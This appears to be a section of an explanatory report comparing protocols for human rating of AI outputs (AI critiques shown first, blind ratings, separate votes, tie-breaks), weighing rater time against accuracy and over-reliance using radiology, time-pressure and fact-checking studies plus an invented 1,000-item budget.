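Claims that AI saves time deserve some suspicion in general. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) included 33 studies that measured time, 67% of which reported a reduction. But its three meta-analyses of comparable studies, covering 12 in total, found no significant effect. *Radiologist burnout* notes that all three randomised studies in that review had a high risk of bias and 19 of its 48 studies declared a relevant conflict of interest.

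Second reading doesn't always take extra time either, since the veterinary radiologists who judged first took no longer than the others. The extra time may depend on how often the aid flags a problem. The European guide cites mammography data in which AI shortened the reading of normal cases and slightly lengthened the reading of abnormal ones. If a critic flagged most outputs, raters would have few quick cases.

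### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how a deadline affects the two orders. Online workers prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line reason. The recommended medicine was the best choice 60% of the time, a second-best choice worth half marks 20% of the time, and wrong the other 20%.

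In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with timers on the screen that recommended 60 seconds per alien. The table shows their average scores and times per question:

| | No timer | With timers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66%, 86 seconds | 51%, 44 seconds |
| Advice first | 77%, 76 seconds | 74%, 41 seconds |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79%, 79 seconds | 76%, 55 seconds |

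Without timers, answering before seeing the advice took about as long as seeing the advice first. With timers, it took 14 seconds longer per question, because people who saw the advice first sped up more than those who answered first. At that pace, a person can answer 29 questions in 20 minutes if they see the advice first, but only 22 if they answer first. The small differences in score between the two orders could be due to chance.

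The faster group also followed more bad advice. When the recommendation was wrong or second-best, people who saw it first gave the same answer 41% of the time without timers and 59% with them. Under time pressure, those who answered first matched it 44% of the time. A deadline therefore increases both the relative time a blind rating takes and the amount of over-reliance it can prevent.

Time pressure may also keep affecting raters after it ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. After working with the timers, people stayed fast when the timers were off.

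### Ratings per hour in fact-checking

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study is closer to the work of rating AI outputs. In its first wave, unassisted raters completed 25.2 ratings per hour, or one every 143 seconds. In the second wave, the average across ten groups was 14.2 per hour, or one every 254 seconds. The difference of nearly two minutes can't be attributed to assistance alone, because several other things changed between the waves.

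The first wave covered all 1,918 sentences, while the second covered only the 611 on which the AI was less confident, which probably take people longer too. One of the ten groups in the second average also had no assistance. The third wave shows that raters' habits matter too. Its practised raters worked on all 1,918 sentences, including the easier ones, and three of its four groups had assistance, but the average across the four was only 13.0 ratings per hour, far below 25.

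In an appendix, Jain and colleagues make the fairer comparison, between groups that rated the same low-confidence sentences in the second wave. Every form of assistance increased the time raters spent per sentence. Raters took longest with search results alone, perhaps because they read the results carefully when they had no other help. Adding the AI's confidence also seemed to slow raters down.

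Raters took much longer with quotations than with no assistance, and longer than with some of the other displays. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters opened the linked websites more often. Evidence may encourage raters to check claims they would otherwise have accepted or ignored, even though it is supposed to reduce the time spent on checking. The extra time is worth spending if it improves the ratings, as it did for new raters in this study, but a developer shouldn't expect the evidence rule to save time.

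### A budget for 1,000 items

This comparison of the protocols uses invented timings. A rater needs four minutes to read and score an output, one minute to read a critique and one minute to check it. Writing a reason for a blind rating and reopening the item together take another half minute. Two critiques take two minutes to read and one and a half to check. With separate votes, 35% of items go to a second rater, as in the earlier worked example.

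The extra minutes could pay for more unaided raters instead. Two raters who disagree on whether an output is correct can't settle the matter, so this alternative needs a third rater for disputes. If each rater is right on 75% of items and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on 84.4% and takes 9.5 minutes per item. The last column shows the overall accuracy if the developer gives as many items as possible this treatment and leaves the rest to one rater:

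| Protocol | Minutes per item | Hours for 1,000 items | Accuracy if unaided raters worked the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 4.0 | 67 | 75.0% |
| Separate votes with a tie-break | 5.4 | 90 | 77.4% |
| Critique from the start | 6.0 | 100 | 78.4% |
| Blind rating first | 6.5 | 108 | 79.3% |
| Two critiques | 7.5 | 125 | 81.0% |

A protocol has to beat the figure in the last column, which is harder than beating one rater working alone. With the gains and losses of the first worked example, showing the critique has to add 3.4 points to be worth the time, which raises the critic's break-even share from 60% to 71%. Assuming a blind rating halves the loss and doesn't change the gain, its break-even share rises from 43% to 63%.

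Separate votes pass easily in this example because the critic's vote takes no rater time. If the critic is right on 80% of items and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, separate votes reach 86% accuracy, nine percentage points more than unaided raters would reach in the same hours. At the tie-break rates of 22% to 49% in the recombined datasets, separate votes would take between 81 and 99 hours. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving expensive experts for the tie-breaks. If those experts earned twice as much per minute as the other raters, the protocol would cost slightly more than blind ratings.

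Two critiques have to add six points, and Google DeepMind's raters gained nothing from theirs.

These thresholds are probably too high, because real raters often make the same mistakes. Five raters with 75% accuracy and unrelated errors would reach about 90% by majority vote. In Google DeepMind's first wave, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a vote among five or six of them was right on 80.6% of sentences, or 84.7% in the paper's appendix. Adding raters therefore produced between a third and two-thirds of the improvement expected if their errors were unrelated.

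A few radiology studies directly compare software with a second person. *Pulmonary Nodules on Multi Detector* (2004) found that software added more nodules to a radiologist's findings than a second radiologist did, when the software was set to allow three false marks per scan. This is partly because the software's findings overlapped less with the radiologists' findings than the radiologists' findings overlapped with each other.

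Such a comparison is difficult to make fair. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* compared AI-assisted readings with a hospital's usual practice, in which a senior radiologist checks a junior's report. The original reports dated from 2019 and 2020, and the same junior radiologists reread the scans with AI in 2024, when they had at least three more years of experience.

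Many experiments also leave out a second look by the same person, an alternative that takes less rater time. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers of colon scans identified 57.5% of patients with polyps on their own and 64.4% after reviewing the software's marks. Some of that gain may come from looking at the scans a second time.

### Cheaper versions

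A developer could collect blind ratings on a random sample and show the critique from the start on everything else. With the timings above, a 10% sample would take 101 hours instead of 108. The saving is small because raters still read and check the critique on every item, which takes most of the rater time. The sample would measure over-reliance but wouldn't protect the other 900 items from it. If the critic is wrong on a fifth of items, the sample would contain about 20 wrong critiques. If raters followed ten of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

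This saving is inferred from invented timings, and mixing procedures may also change how raters treat the critique on ordinary items. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, some participants saw the advice first on a third of the questions, after giving their own answer on another third, and not at all on the rest. When there was no timer and the advice came first, these participants followed bad recommendations more often than people who always saw the advice first.

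A better way to save time would be to take a blind rating on every item but show the critique only when it disagrees with the rater. In the budget, the critic and the rater disagree on 35% of items, so the average time per item falls from 6.5 minutes to 5.2 and the total from 108 hours to 87. Skipping the critique on the other items loses little, because a critique that agrees with a rater's mistaken verdict is unlikely to correct it. But raters would soon learn that a critique means a disagreement, and in the example the critic is right in only 57% of disagreements.

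Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Of the 650 items on which rater and critic agree, both would be wrong on 50 even if their errors were unrelated. If one item in ten has high stakes, a second unaided rating of the 65 or so high-stakes items in this group would take a little over four hours and catch some of the shared mistakes. The developer would have to identify the high-stakes items without relying on the critic. These figures are also inferred.

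Some evidence supports choosing the procedure by rater as well as by item. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. On hard questions with timers, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, with perhaps a hundred answers behind each percentage, and the experiment did not match procedures to individual people.

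Jain and colleagues tested a combination of protocols in which the AI decided the 1,638 sentences it was most confident about, with no human review, and raters voted on the other 280 after seeing quotations without a verdict. The combination was more accurate than the AI alone and needed far less human work than having people rate everything. One rating for each of the 280 sentences takes about 19 hours at the assisted raters' pace of 14.8 per hour, compared with 76 hours for one unaided rating of all 1,918 at the first wave's pace. The true saving may be smaller, because the 14.8 average includes somewhat easier sentences.

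They also tried varying the display according to the AI's confidence, showing raters only quotations for the least certain sentences and fuller fact-checks for the others. This was no more accurate than using one display throughout.

Automatic checks, such as confirming quotations or running tests, can save time by removing a critic's claims before a rater reads them. If a program removed half the claims, reading and checking the critique might take one minute instead of two, and showing the critique from the start would take 83 hours instead of 100. Google DeepMind's program rejected about a third of the AI's attempts before raters saw anything, but the study doesn't show how much rater time this saved because no group saw the unscreened attempts. The rater still has to read the whole output, which takes four of the original six minutes in this budget, and no check on the critic can shorten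 that.
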